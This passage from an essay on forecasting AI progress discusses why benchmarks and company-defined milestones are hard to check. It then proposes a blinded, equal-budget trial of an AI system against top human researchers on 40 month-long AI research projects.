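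Lifland has had some success allowing for errors he can't identify. An earlier version of the group's model put the superhuman coder in December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030, and in August he still thought this looked closer to the truth. He may yet turn out to be wrong, given the November revision. Forecasters who follow the evidence closely have moved their dates by a year or more within months, so a median without a wide range around it is falsely precise.

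### Why these forecasts are hard to check

A forecast needs a test that will still be informative on the forecast date, but leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. METR's pilot survey had a similar problem with RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day. Many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027, so they would learn little about acceleration from seeing it happen. One also suspected that developers would train for the test, even if unintentionally.

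METR's time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. The Redwood Research post estimates that it is about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's own tasks; its author had expected a factor of four. If the horizon doubles every three months, a factor of 20 is 13 months of progress. Two people could therefore disagree by a year about when AI reached a one-month horizon and both be right, because they had different tasks in mind.

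Companies define their own milestones and decide when they have reached them, as OpenAI did with its research intern. *2027*, by the blogger The Random Archivist, says that OpenAI rated a newer model, Astra 6.2, as "High" in AI self-improvement in November. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI gave the rating, but not that the model deserved it. The AI Futures Project's definitions are hard to check for a different reason, which is that no company ever has to choose between all its researchers and all its AI. There is also no agreement on who counts as a "top researcher" or what work the comparison should cover.

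One person Field and colleagues interviewed described a similar problem with legal limits on AI: the more concrete the limit, the less it captures the danger people worry about. People who write forecasting questions have to accept some of that loss to get a clear answer.

### A question that would have a clear answer

One such question would be: *In an independent trial completed by 31 December 2028, will an AI system do at least as well as top human researchers, on the same budget, in 40 month-long AI research projects?*

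"Top human researchers" would mean people whose employers confirm in writing that they led a technical change used in one of the ten highest-scoring models on the ECI. They would work without AI, and the AI system would work without human help. Each side would have a month and the same budget for wages, inference and experiments. The equal budget, an idea taken from Cunningham and colleagues, excludes a system that wins only by outspending the researchers.

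The organisers would write the projects after the developer had frozen the system, so that nobody could train it on them. Twenty of the projects would have a measurable goal, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given score. The organisers would repeat each result in a larger training run that neither side had seen, to catch methods that work only at small scale. The other 20 would be open-ended, and five judges would vote for the better report without knowing which side had written each one.

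The answer is yes if the AI system wins at least 20 of the 40 comparisons. A system exactly as good as the researchers would pass about 56 per cent of the time, while one that would win only 35 per cent of comparisons in the long run would pass about 4 per cent of the time. The question is void if nobody runs such a trial, so that a "no" can't mean merely that nobody paid for one. At $300 an hour, the researchers' wages alone would be about $1.9 million, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

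Four published records would settle the question: the results of the larger training runs, the judges' votes, itemised spending for both sides, and complete logs showing that no person helped the AI system. A "yes" would show that AI can match top human researchers, but not that it speeds up AI progress. To measure that, the organisers would also have to track companies' algorithmic efficiency, including that of unreleased models.
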